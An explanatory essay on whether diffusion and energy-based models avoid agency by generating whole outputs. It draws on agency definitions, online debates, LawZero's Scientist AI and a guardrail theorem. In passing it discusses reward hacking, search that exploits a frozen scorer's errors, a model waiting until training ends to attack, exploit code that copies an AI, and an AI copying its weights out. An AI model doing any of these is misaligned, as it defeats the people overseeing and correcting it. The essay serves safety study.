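# Do diffusion and energy-based models avoid agency by generating whole outputs?

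## Denoising, energy minimization and choosing step by step

A generative model is a program that learns the statistics of a set of examples, such as photographs or web pages, and then produces new examples of the same kind. The models behind most chatbots write text one small piece at a time. Most image generators instead use diffusion, which starts from random noise and gradually removes it over many passes, revising the whole picture in each pass. Energy-based models, which date back to the 1980s, give every candidate output a number that measures how badly it fits, and a separate procedure then searches for a candidate with a low number.

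These differences have led to the claim that a system that produces its whole output at once is safer than an agent, because it never picks one action after another and therefore makes no choices and pursues no goals. An agent here is, roughly, a system that selects its outputs for the effects they will have. Whether the claim holds depends on how these systems produce their outputs and on what counts as agency, which existing definitions disagree about.

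### One piece at a time

Autoregressive generation produces an output piece by piece, each piece conditioned on those before it. For text the pieces are tokens, meaning words or fragments of words. Write a text x as the tokens x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on. The chain rule of probability then gives

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

where the bar means "given". A neural network supplies the factors. It takes the text so far and returns a probability for every possible next token; the program draws one, appends it and runs the network again. Training adjusts the network so that real texts get a high probability. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a book-length introduction to the field, counts exact probabilities among the strengths of this method, and slow sampling and a fixed order among its costs.

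The chain rule of probability holds for every distribution over sequences, in whatever order the pieces are taken, so generating text from left to right does not in principle limit which distributions over whole texts a model can represent. An autoregressive model and a diffusion model could assign the same probability to every text, and a reader who saw only the finished texts could not tell the models apart. If one is more of an agent than the other, the difference must lie in how they produce their outputs or in what each method tends to learn in practice.

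### Cleaning up noise

Diffusion has a half that involves no learning. Take a training image x₀ and mix it with random (Gaussian) noise ε:

xᵢ = aᵢ · x₀ + √(1 − aᵢ²) · ε

The index i counts noise levels, and aᵢ shrinks from nearly 1 to nearly 0, so almost nothing remains of the image at the last level. The network learns to reverse this process. The training program picks an image, a noise level and some noise at random, gives the network the mixture, and has it predict the noise. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted noise and the real noise. This is the entire standard objective, and it doesn't depend on what anyone later does with the images. It is closely related to the autoregressive objective. Both push up the probability of the training data, but the autoregressive objective uses the exact probability, while the diffusion objective uses a lower bound on it.

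A very noisy image could have come from many different clean images. Under a squared-error loss, the best prediction is the average of all of them, which is a blur, so the sampler takes many small steps rather than a single jump from noise to picture. At each step, the network estimates the clean image, and the sampler moves the draft part of the way toward that estimate and then adds a little fresh noise. According to *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, the standard version needs about 1,000 steps, and each depends on the result of the one before. Early steps settle the overall layout and later ones fill in detail. The sampler works on the whole image at once, in the sense that every step updates every pixel, but it still produces the image through a long sequence of steps.

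Diffusion also differs less sharply from step-by-step generation than it seems to. In *Perspectives on diffusion* (2023), Dieleman points out that the user can choose the number of sampling steps without retraining the model, and that a deterministic version of the sampler produces an image determined entirely by the starting noise. He also describes diffusion on natural images as a kind of autoregression from coarse features to fine ones, but warns that the analogy depends on the statistics of natural images and may not carry over to language.

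Dieleman says that "diffusion" now means almost the same as iterative refinement, and that it covers methods for text that involve no diffusion process in the mathematical sense (some of them use blanked-out words as their noise). He notes that if every model that undoes a gradual corruption counts, then all autoregressive models are diffusion models too. Deleting a text word by word from the end is a gradual corruption, and an autoregressive model undoes it by writing the text. So the fact that a model is called a diffusion model gives little support to an argument about its safety.

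A denoising step can also be described using the score of a distribution, and this description links diffusion to energy. The score is the gradient of the log-probability, ∇ log p(x), which gives the direction in which a small change to x raises its probability fastest. (It is unrelated to marks or rewards.) If a noisy draft is a clean image plus noise of variance σ², the draft's score given that image is the image minus the draft, divided by σ², which points from the draft toward the clean image. Predicting the noise and learning the score are therefore the same task up to a scaling factor, and a denoising step is a small move toward more probable images with some randomness added.

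### Low energy

An energy-based model gives every candidate x a number E(x), its energy, with low energy for a good fit. The usual way to turn energies into probabilities is

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

where Z is the total of exp(−E(x)) over all possible candidates and makes the probabilities add up to one. For anything the size of an image nobody can compute Z. The score does not need it, though. Z is the same for every x, so it vanishes when one takes the gradient, and what remains is ∇ log p(x) = −∇E(x). The score is the downhill direction of the energy. A trained diffusion model therefore supplies the slope of an energy landscape at each noise level, even if nobody ever wrote the energy down, and it is a mistake to treat the two families as unrelated designs.

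What one does with the landscape is a separate matter. The textbook recipe for drawing samples, Langevin dynamics, repeats the update

x ← x − η · ∇E(x) + √(2η) · ε

with a small step size η and fresh noise ε each time. After enough steps, and under mild conditions, it visits each region in proportion to its probability. Without the noise term the same update is plain gradient descent, which rolls into a nearby valley and stays there. Consider a model with only two possible outputs, A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, so that A has the lower energy. A sampler returns B one time in ten. A procedure that finds the minimum returns A every time.

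In practice, Langevin sampling can take extremely long to move between low-energy regions that are far apart. This is one reason diffusion models use a series of noise levels. Heavy noise smooths the energy landscape, so the sampler can reach roughly the right region before the details appear.

The difference between sampling and minimizing matters more when the energy does not come from data. If E is fitted to photographs, its minimum is the image to which the model assigns the highest probability, which may not look like a typical photograph. The formula is the same when a designer defines E directly, for example as the distance between a robot's hand and a cup, but minimizing it then means searching for an output that brings about a result.

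In the Machine Learning Street Talk podcast interview *Dr. Jeff Beck* (2026), the computational neuroscientist Jeff Beck says that an ordinary network minimizes an objective function only over its weights, while an energy-based model also minimizes over its internal states. An energy-based model therefore still optimizes each time it runs, whereas an ordinary network optimizes only during training.

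### Pushing the output toward a target

People rarely want just any sample. They want a picture that matches a caption, or one that human judges would like. Let r(x) measure how well an output does on such a target. Guidance aims at a tilted version of the model's distribution,

p(x) · exp(w · r(x))

rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. The number w is the guidance strength. In terms of gradients, the sampler follows ∇ log p(x) + w · ∇r(x), so each denoising step gets an extra push toward high r. In terms of energy, somebody has subtracted w · r(x) from E(x).

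In the two-output model, let r be 0 for A and 1 for B. The chance of B rises quickly with w, from 10% at w = 0 to about 23% at w = 1, 94% at w = 5 and above 99.9% at w = 10. If the original model gives an output zero probability, it stays at zero for any w, because the tilt only reweights the original probabilities.

The method only roughly achieves what the formula describes. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* shows that adding the push at every step does not in general produce samples from the tilted distribution, even with perfect scores and perfect numerical integration.

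The same book derives the same formula from reinforcement learning. Suppose we retrain a model to maximize its average reward r minus a penalty for drifting from the original model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are) measures the drift, and β sets the size of the penalty. The best solution is the original distribution times exp(r(x)/β), again rescaled, which is the guidance formula with w = 1/β. Both methods therefore aim at the same distribution, although guidance changes only the sampling and reinforcement learning changes the weights. According to *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, a small β, which gives the reward more influence, leads to less variety, a larger departure from the original model, and a greater risk of reward hacking (outputs that exploit flaws in the reward). So a diffusion model guided by a reward is under the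 same pressure as one trained on it.

### Policies and rewards

The terms for describing choice come from sequential decision problems, in which a system in some situation takes an action. The world then moves to a new situation that depends on the action, the system may receive a numerical reward, and the cycle repeats. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each situation. A trajectory is a whole run of situations and actions treated as one object. Solving the problem means finding a policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for somewhat less. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes reinforcement learning as a search for such a policy. The rewards come either directly from people or from a reward function, a program that stands in for them.

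An autoregressive language model fits the definition of a policy directly, with the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action. This probably explains some of the appeal of the idea that generating whole outputs is fundamentally different. But a policy is only a relation between inputs and outputs, as Beck remarks in the interview, and if executing one were enough for agency, a rock would be an agent.

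### What would count as an agent

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective that the system itself explicitly represents. Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on the algorithm it runs, and its behaviour alone can't settle the question. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, for example, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. They hold that image classifiers are generally not optimizers either, although training has optimized them for low error. They worry that a network could also learn to run a planning algorithm of its own. In a footnote, they acknowledge that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for the coherent pursuit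 of an unsafe objective.

This test requires examining a system's internals, which is often hard to do. A program that simulates thousands of possible futures and picks the best one can behave exactly like a lookup table containing the same answers. Beck makes this point and settles for a test based on simplicity. He is willing to call a system an agent if the shortest good model of its behaviour is one that plans.

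In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton, Kumar and colleagues object to defining agents by how well an objective compresses their behaviour, a definition similar to that fallback. A system that can only do one of two things has hardly any behaviour to compress. And a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe might count as an agent, since its behaviour is optimal for reducing the flow of water. They instead count a system as an agent if it would switch to another policy once its actions had different effects. The rock fails this test because it would stay where it is even if the pipe were wider.

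Their worked example has a mouse on the middle one of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse slips the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore gets the cheese 70% of the time and going left 30%. If the probability that the cheese is on the right drops to 0.1, and the mouse learns this over repeated trials, it starts going left. It matters a lot that the mouse learns of the change. A chess engine that searches ahead would pass the test of Hubinger and colleagues, but if someone secretly changed how knights move, it would keep playing by the old rules.

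A thermostat fails this adaptation test. If someone rewires the heater to cool the room, the thermostat keeps switching it as before. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and the process that created it pass when taken together. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most policies from reinforcement learning. A trained policy with frozen weights generally fails, but the policy and its training process together count as an agent. They regard this as an insight because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

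The test gives different results for different generative models. A diffusion model fitted to a fixed set of photographs comes out of training the same whatever effects its pictures later have, so it seems to fail the test even when training is counted. A model trained on rewards for the effects of its outputs would come out differently if those effects changed. Language models are a harder case, because a user can tell them in the prompt that an action now has a different effect, and a capable one may well answer differently without any change to its weights.

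LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded to build AI without agency, uses a looser scheme in *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). It rests agency on three pillars, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display weights, whereas a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome in the world to another, other things being equal. A chess engine has it because it prefers winning to losing. An ordinary classifier, fitted to make its observations probable, does not, but a classifier that artificially puts double weight on one class does. Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning. A system is agentic to the extent that it is high on all three.

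On this scheme, a model of human text is not goal-directed as a predictor. But instruction tuning, reinforcement learning or software wrapped around it can easily make it goal-directed, because it imitates text by people who have goals. LawZero's own training proposal targets the goal-directedness pillar and also restricts affordances.

It is less certain how much removing one pillar improves safety. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which set out the same pillars a year earlier, argued that eliminating any one of them would be enough to mitigate most categories of loss-of-control risk. Fornasiere and colleagues start from the weaker claim that removing one substantially reduces the risks. The weaker claim is easier to defend because the pillars are matters of degree and a user can add affordances to a finished model in an afternoon.

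### What the claim could mean

None of these tests measures whether a model produces its output whole or in pieces. To argue that a model is not an agent because it generates everything at once, one must therefore connect how it generates its output to something the tests do measure. There are at least three possible connections, and each needs different evidence.

One reading of the claim is that the model acquires no goals in training. That concerns the weights, so testing it requires examining the loss function and any later training. The noise-prediction loss depends only on examples and noise. A loss that includes a reward depends on results, which reopens the question of whether the model acquires goals, whatever its architecture.

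The claim could also mean that the model makes no choices while generating, which depends more on how the sampler runs than on the weights. A diffusion model never commits to its first word or first action and then moves on to the next, which supports the claim. But it does go through a thousand or so steps in strict order, most of them with a random draw, and energy minimization is by construction a search through candidates. Whether the claim holds in this sense depends largely on whether a denoising step counts as a decision.

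Finally, the claim could be that the outputs do not steer the world when somebody uses them. This depends on what the outputs are connected to, which is what the affordances pillar covers. The same kind of network and the same sampler can produce a picture for a screen or a trajectory for a robot's motors.

A system can satisfy one of these readings and fail another. A diffusion model trained on recordings of human drivers, without any reward, might have no goals of its own and still steer a car. A sampler under very strong guidance might push every draft hard toward a target but produce only a picture that one person looks at and deletes.

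## The case that generating whole outputs avoids agency

The claim that a system avoids agency by producing its output whole has few defenders in print. What exists is a handful of narrower arguments, from blog posts, comment threads and a company's website, each of which supports part of it. Put together, they run roughly like this:

- A model trained to reproduce examples can learn very complicated concepts well, and nothing in that training rewards it for caring about what happens after it has produced its output.
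- More computing power makes the model's outputs more like the examples. It doesn't push them toward freakish extremes.
- When the model fails, it produces a defective picture or an unworkable plan, and an unworkable plan does no harm.
- The model only proposes or checks. A person or another program chooses and acts.

Nobody discussed below defends this whole case, and much of it applies equally to models that write one token at a time.

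### Faces and noses

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Katja Grace, 2022) lists gaps in the standard argument that superhuman AI would threaten human existence, including one that concerns Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that human value is fragile. Yudkowsky had argued that if a description of what people want left out a single component, such as boredom, the future it ranked best might be one perfect moment repeated again and again. Grace answered that human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong, yet face generators that learn from examples don't leave out noses. She showed eight unselected pictures from a website of artificial portraits, where almost none of the faces are obviously malformed, though she once saw one made of neon green goo. She suggested that a person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, just as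 a child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose. She expects a system that learns from examples to make smaller errors.

This supports the premise about learning complicated concepts, but it isn't an argument about how a system generates its output. The portraits did come from a system that generates whole pictures, a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, one network (the generator) turns random numbers into a picture in a single pass, and another (the discriminator) learns to tell the generator's pictures from real ones.

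Grace comes closer to the claim about agency elsewhere in the same piece. She imagines, though not as a forecast, a world where the pressure toward goal-directed AI is weak and most economic demand is for systems like GPT or DALL-E, which transform inputs in some known way and don't try to bring about an outcome. She counts GPT as a tool even though it writes token by token, so her distinction between tools and agents doesn't depend on whether a system generates its output whole or piece by piece.

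She also describes a system built from a huge number of reflexes, such as "if body is in hallway, move North", which together form something like a field of arrows showing which way to move in every state. She thinks such a system could reliably tidy a house without looking for strange new ways to do it. The score that a diffusion model learns is also a field of arrows, but over drafts instead of positions in a hallway. The resemblance is suggestive, but her point depends on where the arrows came from. She expects the system not to look for new ways because no process optimizing for the outcome produced its behaviour.

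Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied on Twitter, "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". His reply depends on the difference between sampling and optimizing. A face generator produces typical faces, but the image that a trained face detector scores highest usually doesn't look like a face.

The researcher Ege Erdil, who agreed with Soares, gave an example from protein design. One can train a network to predict some property of a protein from its structure, freeze the network, and then search for the structure with the best predicted property. The search returns garbage because it leaves the region where the network's predictions are accurate. He said the same happens if one freezes the discriminator of a GAN and keeps training the generator to fool it. Training then optimizes the generator entirely to exploit a defect in the discriminator.

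Grace and Soares were describing different procedures, and both descriptions seem correct. Grace's pictures are good evidence about samplers but weak evidence about what happens when someone attaches a strong search to what a model has learned. Soares evidently expects powerful AI to involve such a search.

### From faces to plans

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, defended Grace in online comments and extended her point to plans. He asked why anyone would freeze the discriminator and then search for its defects. Diffusion models don't train two networks against each other. A larger network and more data make their pictures more realistic, and he argued that one can also use any amount of computation on sampling without getting anything like a maximally face-like image. The noise-prediction loss supports his claim as it applies to training, because it has no term for how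 much a picture resembles a face.

A diffusion planner is a diffusion model that generates whole trajectories, from which a robot or program takes its actions. In Cannell's version, a denoiser trained on trajectories produces plausible plans, and a learned scoring model guides the denoising toward plans that reach some target. Improving the denoiser makes the plans more realistic, while improving the scoring model makes them reach the target more often. If the system fails the way a bad image generator does, it produces an unrealistic plan, which Cannell considers a harmless failure.

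Cannell calls such a system a planning agent, so he is not claiming that it lacks goals. He expects that with enough capability it would become a superhuman planner with a superhuman steering mechanism. He also describes how it could kill people, comparing this to an image model that returns an utterly realistic picture of a corpse when asked for a happy child. The corresponding plan would work perfectly but have a terrible result, because the scoring model was too weak to tell good plans from bad ones or because somebody had set the guidance badly. He denies only one particular kind of failure, in which optimization drives the system to a grotesque extreme.

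Unrealistic plans are harmless only if someone notices that they are unrealistic before carrying them out. A drone that tries to follow an impossible trajectory will fail to execute the plan, but it can still crash into a wall.

Cannell also concedes that turning up the guidance produces bizarre images and, in planners, trajectories that score higher but are less realistic. He regards this as a badly chosen setting and compares it to building a great AI and then crippling it. That is fair for image generators, where the user sees the damage immediately, but someone who runs a planner for results has an ongoing reason to turn the guidance up.

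The claim about unlimited computation holds when the computation goes to extra denoising steps, which bring the samples closer to the learned distribution. It fails when the program draws many plans and keeps the one with the highest score, because that is a search, even if every plan comes from the same harmless sampler. Suppose the scoring model mistakenly gives its top score to one plan in a thousand. A batch of ten plans contains such a mistake about 1% of the time, and a batch of ten thousand contains one more than 99.99% of the time. If the mistakes outscore the good plans, the program will pick one from the larger batch almost every time, and the plan may look realistic.

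### Imitation and its limits

Erdil mainly objected that a model that only learns what people would do in a given situation can't do much better than people. It might be faster and cheaper, but it would not produce plans no human would think of, and it would repeat human mistakes. Another commenter said that going beyond human performance takes either hand-built machinery or something like reinforcement learning, which soon leads to the failures people worry about.

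Cannell answered that the trajectories need not come from people, because the denoiser could train on runs simulated inside a world model, a learned model that predicts the results of actions. He thought the world model should also predict the planner's own behaviour. He acknowledged that this increasingly biases the training trajectories toward the planner's target. But he thought one could adjust for the bias, and that some of it was necessary anyway, because nobody wants to use much computation on futures that turn out badly.

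This answers the objection about capability well, but it gives up much of what made the system seem safe. A planner trained on recordings of people stays close to what people do. Once the training data are skewed toward the planner's own target, what the model learns depends on what its actions achieve, as in reinforcement learning. By Kenton and colleagues' test, the planner and its training loop together would probably count as an agent, because the loop would produce different plans if the effects of actions changed.

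Staying near human behaviour isn't obviously safe either. Erdil mentioned quantilizers, a proposed kind of AI that pursues a goal but takes only actions that are reasonably probable under some reference distribution, such as what humans do. He pointed out that a human might well try to build an expected utility maximizer (a machine that relentlessly pursues one measure of value), so a human reference distribution wouldn't rule that out.

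He also doubted that the scoring model would work on plans unlike any in its training data. Image generators already struggle with sufficiently unusual descriptions, he said, and a general AI would face stranger situations in which a single mistake does far more harm. Cannell replied that developers would keep retraining the scoring model as the planner improved, test the whole system in sealed simulations, and spend much more time evaluating plans than executing them. He also noted that networks became superhuman at recognizing images long before any network could generate realistic ones, which he took as a bit of evidence that judging plans is easier than producing them.

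The history of image recognition supports this less than it might seem to, for a reason Erdil and Ronny Fernandez had already agreed on in their discussion. People can tell almost without error whether a picture shows a face, so training data for recognition are easy to get and mistakes are easy to spot. People can't judge a plan whose effects play out over years as reliably, and retraining the scoring model helps only if someone can supply the right scores.

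Another commenter criticized Cannell's position from the opposite side, arguing that diffusion planning is far too weak to worry about. The commenter wrote that Monte Carlo tree search, which explores branching sequences of moves and concentrates on the promising ones, is much better both at finding rare plans of very high value and at exploiting errors in the world model, because it optimizes too hard for the model to stay valid. Cannell replied that tree search doesn't scale well enough to matter for general AI. Neither offered measurements. If the commenter is right, diffusion planners behave well largely because they optimize gently, and a developer who wanted stronger results would be tempted to optimize harder.

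### Objectives that end with the episode

Cannell's argument leaves open whether the planner cares about anything. *Generative, Episodic Objectives for Safe AI*, an essay from when GPT-3 and DALL-E 2 were the standard examples of generative models, argues that ordinary training gives a model no long-term goals, even if the model has superhuman intelligence. The argument rests on two properties of the training objective.

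One reason to think these models avoid agency is that their objective is generative, meaning that it rewards them for producing text, images or sound like those in the training data. The essay calls a dangerous output an "attack text", for example source code with a hidden exploit that lets the AI copy itself. Web text contains almost no attack text. Malicious code in public repositories consists mostly of crypto-mining scams and vandalism, and scientific preprints may be seriously flawed, but they don't contain dangerous trickery.

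The other property is that the objective is episodic. Training scores each output by itself and never rewards an output for helping later ones score well. The essay gives the example of a model capable enough to predict that planting self-copying code would help it generate likelier texts in the future, and that a computer worm aimed at pesticide controls would increase the number of insects in the world. According to the essay, both facts would have about the same influence on what the model writes, which is almost none. The model starts with no goals, and it could learn a goal about the paperclips of the next ten seconds as easily as one about all the paperclips there will ever be.

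The essay treats these properties as two layers of protection, each sufficient on its own. An AI whose plans must produce results within about ten hours of human-equivalent work could not realistically complete a serious hostile act. A text generator would not learn to write attack texts even if it cared about later episodes, because nobody runs its texts during training, so writing one never lowers the loss. The essay considers it implausible that the model would learn to wait until training is over and then attack, since it would have to use parameters to detect the end of training, and gradient descent would keep overwriting them with something useful.

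The essay groups GPT-3, DALL-E 2 and GANs together as sharing the generative objective, so its argument gives no reason to think diffusion models are safer than other generative models. The rarity of attack texts is also less reassuring than it sounds, because it is an average over all prompts. An exploit that is very rare across the whole web may still be quite likely given a prompt that asks for one.

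The claim that nobody runs the texts during training is no longer true of leading language models, whose developers routinely run generated code and reward what works. The essay predicted that the generative objective would be hard to remove because it can use so much readily available data. Developers did keep it for the first stage of training, then added rewards.

A commenter on the essay agreed with its main point but asked what to tell robotics teams that already use diffusion for planning. The commenter argued that a very strong diffusion planner might base its plans on consequences much further in the future, and might then pursue goals it was never meant to have. The commenter's reason was that an autoregressive model only has to shape its internal activity to predict the next element, whereas a diffusion model has to stay stable under noise in every direction, which could help it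 combine lessons across examples. Someone replied that they had never heard of diffusion for planning, and that a diffusion model for text is still trained to match its data within one short episode.

The reply is correct about the objective, but it doesn't address what a planner might learn while meeting it. That worry is worth taking seriously because when a diffusion planner denoises a whole trajectory, the end is already in the draft while the sampler is still revising the beginning, so a distant consequence can directly influence the first action. The contrast with autoregressive models is probably overdrawn, since predicting the next line of a proof or plan often requires some prediction of where it is going. The commenter also cited no experiment. But if the argument is right, generating whole outputs makes it easier to steer toward distant results, which counts against the claim that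 it avoids agency.

### A checker of constraints

For energy-based models, the closest thing to this claim is in *Kona 1.0*, Logical Intelligence's product page for its main energy-based model, which describes Kona as "not a chatbot, assistant, or generator". The page says Kona sits beneath other AI systems, evaluates which actions are valid, safe and permissible before they happen, and enforces constraints rather than predicting likely outcomes. A model that did only this would closely fit the premise about checking.

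*Energy-Based Models for Reasoning, LLMs for the Interface* (January 2026), Logical Intelligence's technical account, is rather different. It states that "reasoning is adaptive planning" and that reasoning traces, the intermediate work a model produces before its answer, are current plans. It describes proofs, chip design, robotics and scheduling as sharing a structure, with a space of states, constraints and objectives, and a search for a trajectory that stays valid from start to finish. Kona "simultaneously generates complete reasoning traces", assigns each an energy, identifies which part is broken, and edits that part using approximate gradients.

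Logical Intelligence describes Kona as writing a plan and then improving it by energy minimization. On this description, Kona is a generator in the ordinary sense, whereas a pure checker would judge a plan without changing it. How much this matters for agency depends on whether the energy encodes only rules or also an objective about the world. If it encodes only rules, the search can stop at the first valid solution. But the company lists high-frequency trading and energy grid optimization among its intended problems, and it is hard to see how anyone would pose those without an objective.

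Logical Intelligence's evidence for its approach is a public demonstration, reported in *What Sudoku Reveals About AI Reasoning Architectures* (2026), in which Kona competed with several language models on hard Sudoku puzzles. By the company's own figures, after about a week Kona had solved 96.2% of its puzzles, averaging 313 milliseconds per puzzle. The language models had a combined success rate of 2%, and the best of them, GPT-5.2, had solved 6.9%. Kona proposes a complete grid, checks all the constraints at once and revises the parts that violate them. The company blames the language models' failure on token-by-token generation, which it calls an inherent structural limitation that more computation can't fix.

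The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. Kona had learned the constraints of Sudoku beforehand (though not from solved puzzles, the company says), while the language models had no special training on it. Logical Intelligence also switched off code execution for the language models, because otherwise they could have written a conventional program that solves Sudoku by trial and error. This was reasonable for a test of unaided reasoning, but the result has little bearing on agency, since such a program would solve the puzzles too and nobody attributes goals to it. The demonstration does suggest that revising a whole draft helps when many constraints interact, an ability that would be just as useful to an agent making plans.

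### Proposing without acting

In the company's own products, a separate program called Aleph coordinates calls to Kona, language models and other tools. Eric Drexler, a researcher who has long argued against picturing advanced AI as a single unified agent, bases safety on a deliberate division of labour. His Open Agency Model separates writing proposals from choosing among them and executing them, so the part that comes up with a plan has no power to carry it out.

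A diffusion model could write the proposals in such an arrangement, and an energy-based model could score them. But a language model could write the proposals token by token just as well, because the safety comes from keeping the parts separate rather than from the type of generator. The system as a whole is still an agent because it selects actions for their effects, and *Giving AIs safe motivations* describes open agency as, roughly, "building more transparent agents out of still-black-box ML components". People can read the proposals and refuse them, which is a real advantage as long as they understand what they are reading. If the people in charge let a program execute the highest-scoring proposal automatically, the system again plans and acts without anyone's approval, even though its parts are still separate.

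## The case that the training objective decides, whatever the architecture

Several arguments that models avoid agency by generating whole outputs depend on how the models are trained, and they apply equally to a chatbot. One could therefore hold that if a model lacks goals, it is because of what its developers trained it on, and that the order in which it produces its output makes no difference. The pseudonymous alignment researcher porby defends a version of this view for text predictors, and LawZero has built a research programme on a stricter version.

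### Goal agnosticism

In his *FAQ* on goal agnosticism, written when GPT-4 and Claude 2 were current, porby sets two conditions for a system to count as goal agnostic. The chance that randomly sampling its behaviour yields a dangerously capable optimizer that resists correction must be negligible, roughly like the chance of guessing a block of text from its cryptographic hash. It must also be impossible to describe the system as having unconditional preferences about the outside world. Any preferences it has concern only which output goes with which input.

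He illustrates this with a switch. In one position a bot does nothing, and in the other a malicious bot works toward the worst outcome it can find. The combined system has no unconditional preferences about the world, because what it pursues depends on the switch. But a random flip starts the malicious bot half the time, so the system fails the condition on random behaviour. He compares a large language model to a switch with 10^500 positions, where the prompt sets the position and only one position starts the malicious bot.

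Porby explains why training would produce such a system with the example of a network that learns to predict both a chess player and a player of antichess, a variant in which the aim is to lose one's pieces. If the network applies a preference for losing pieces to an ordinary chess game, it predicts the wrong move, and training weakens the preference there. The preference remains only on the condition that the game is antichess. If the data also includes other games, players of every skill level, ordinary writing, computer programs and logs of physical experiments, almost no preference is common to all of it.

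The argument depends on broad training data as well as the loss. Porby accepts that a network trained to predict one particular human in all conditions would not be goal agnostic, because that human has preferences about the world. So a diffusion model trained on billions of varied pictures fits his argument much better than one trained on a single expert's driving, although both use the same noise-prediction loss.

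He also asks whether a predictor might develop the goal of predicting well, and make one prediction worse so that later ones are easier. Ordinary language-model training discourages this, because the worse prediction raises the loss and no later gain makes up for it. A reinforcement learning reward for the number of correct predictions in a whole episode could encourage it. The standard diffusion loss works like ordinary language-model training in this respect. The network trains on real images with noise added, never on its own partly denoised images, so making one denoising step worse to help the next would only raise the loss. If developers instead reward the finished image, every step shares the credit, and a worse step that helps later ones can increase the reward.

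Porby concedes that none of this protects against the characters a predictor produces. A goal-agnostic predictor can play strong chess if prompted suitably, and the player it imitates has preferences about the board. His reasons for expecting the predictor to stay close to prediction don't apply to characters with arbitrary goals. If someone conditions a strong predictor to produce only catastrophic sequences, the result is a catastrophe. But he says people have to make such a system do bad things, whereas a strong optimizer drives toward them by default.

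Architecture still matters in porby's view. He imagines a network that passes each input to a simulated world, whose inhabitants spend years producing the prediction. The loss could be the same as a language model's, but there would be far more room for goals between input and output. A diffusion sampler also does a lot of computation between the initial noise and the result, though the standard loss gives it a target at every noise level. An energy-based model that runs a long search and receives a loss only on its final answer is less constrained, so by porby's reasoning it should be more worrying.

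### Consequence invariance

LawZero would train its proposed system, Scientist AI, on records that separate "X is true" from "someone wrote X", to keep it from picking up the goals of the people who wrote its training text. The model would then have to infer whether X is true, rather than repeat X merely because people do.

The other main ingredient is consequence invariance, the rule that no training signal may depend on the effects of a prediction. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer in Brazil's World Cup team who has to forecast the result of a match. He can make sure he is right by predicting a defeat and throwing the match. Training would encourage this if it rewarded forecasts for coming true after their release, but not if it scored them against a fixed set of past records.

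Besides reinforcement learning, Fornasiere and colleagues' rule excludes objectives that optimize for anticipated future performance, as in model-based planning. The rule still allows the model to learn to predict consequences, including those of its own answers. In training, the model treats these as hypotheticals, estimating how probable an event would be if the model gave a certain answer. They say that getting accurate answers to such hypothetical questions is an open problem.

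*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) expresses the rule as a symmetry. If future events are relabelled in a way that leaves the past alone and preserves the probabilities the model starts from, training must treat a predictor and its relabelled version alike. In the paper's example, a number starts at 0 and moves up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast affects the odds. A predictor with this symmetry can't steer the number to +5 from both above and below, because any pull toward +5 must have a mirror image toward −5. It could still steer toward 0, which is its own mirror image, so the symmetry rules out only some goals.

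An estimator that only returns probabilities can't come up with hypotheses or plans. LawZero therefore adds a generator, which may produce misleading or even self-serving arguments, and uses the neutral estimator to filter its output. Fornasiere and colleagues compare this to proof systems in which a limited but trustworthy verifier checks a powerful, untrusted prover. The estimator also checks its own answers. Suppose a user asks whether certain steps would yield at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin, and the estimator puts the probability at 55%. Before releasing that number, the surrounding software has the estimator calculate the probability that the release would cause a harm on the designers' list. If that probability is 30%, the software withholds the number.

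As in Drexler's model, the type of generator makes no difference. But a generator that produces outputs until one passes will tend to find the estimator's mistakes, as a search against a frozen face detector does. Bengio (2025) acknowledges in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that developers would have to design agents that don't exploit such weaknesses.

### What the theorem proves

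The theorem of Bengio and colleagues concerns the estimator, which they call the Predictor, behind a guardrail that withholds risky answers. The designers first name a harmful event, such as the system copying its weights to an outside server. A Predictor is dangerous if releasing its guarded answers would raise the odds of that event by more than a chosen amount, compared with releasing nothing. Now sort all possible Predictors into bands with similar training loss. At every step of training,

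probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C · R

where R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the weights are still random, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share within a band. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion.

The proof is a few lines of algebra. It assumes that C is finite and that training never reaches Predictors that had no chance of appearing at the start. Consequence invariance is a reason to expect C to be small, but the inequality holds without it. Bengio and colleagues argue that C should be small but don't prove it.

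Bengio and colleagues expect R to be small because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors. Suppose a chatbot could seriously harm 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approved 100 critical replies to each of them. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They call these numbers illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. Real errors could be far from independent, since a single misconception about how people come to depend on a chatbot might affect all 10,000 judgments. They acknowledge in an appendix that dangerous Predictors may not be rare if the relevant errors lie along directions in which the loss hardly changes.

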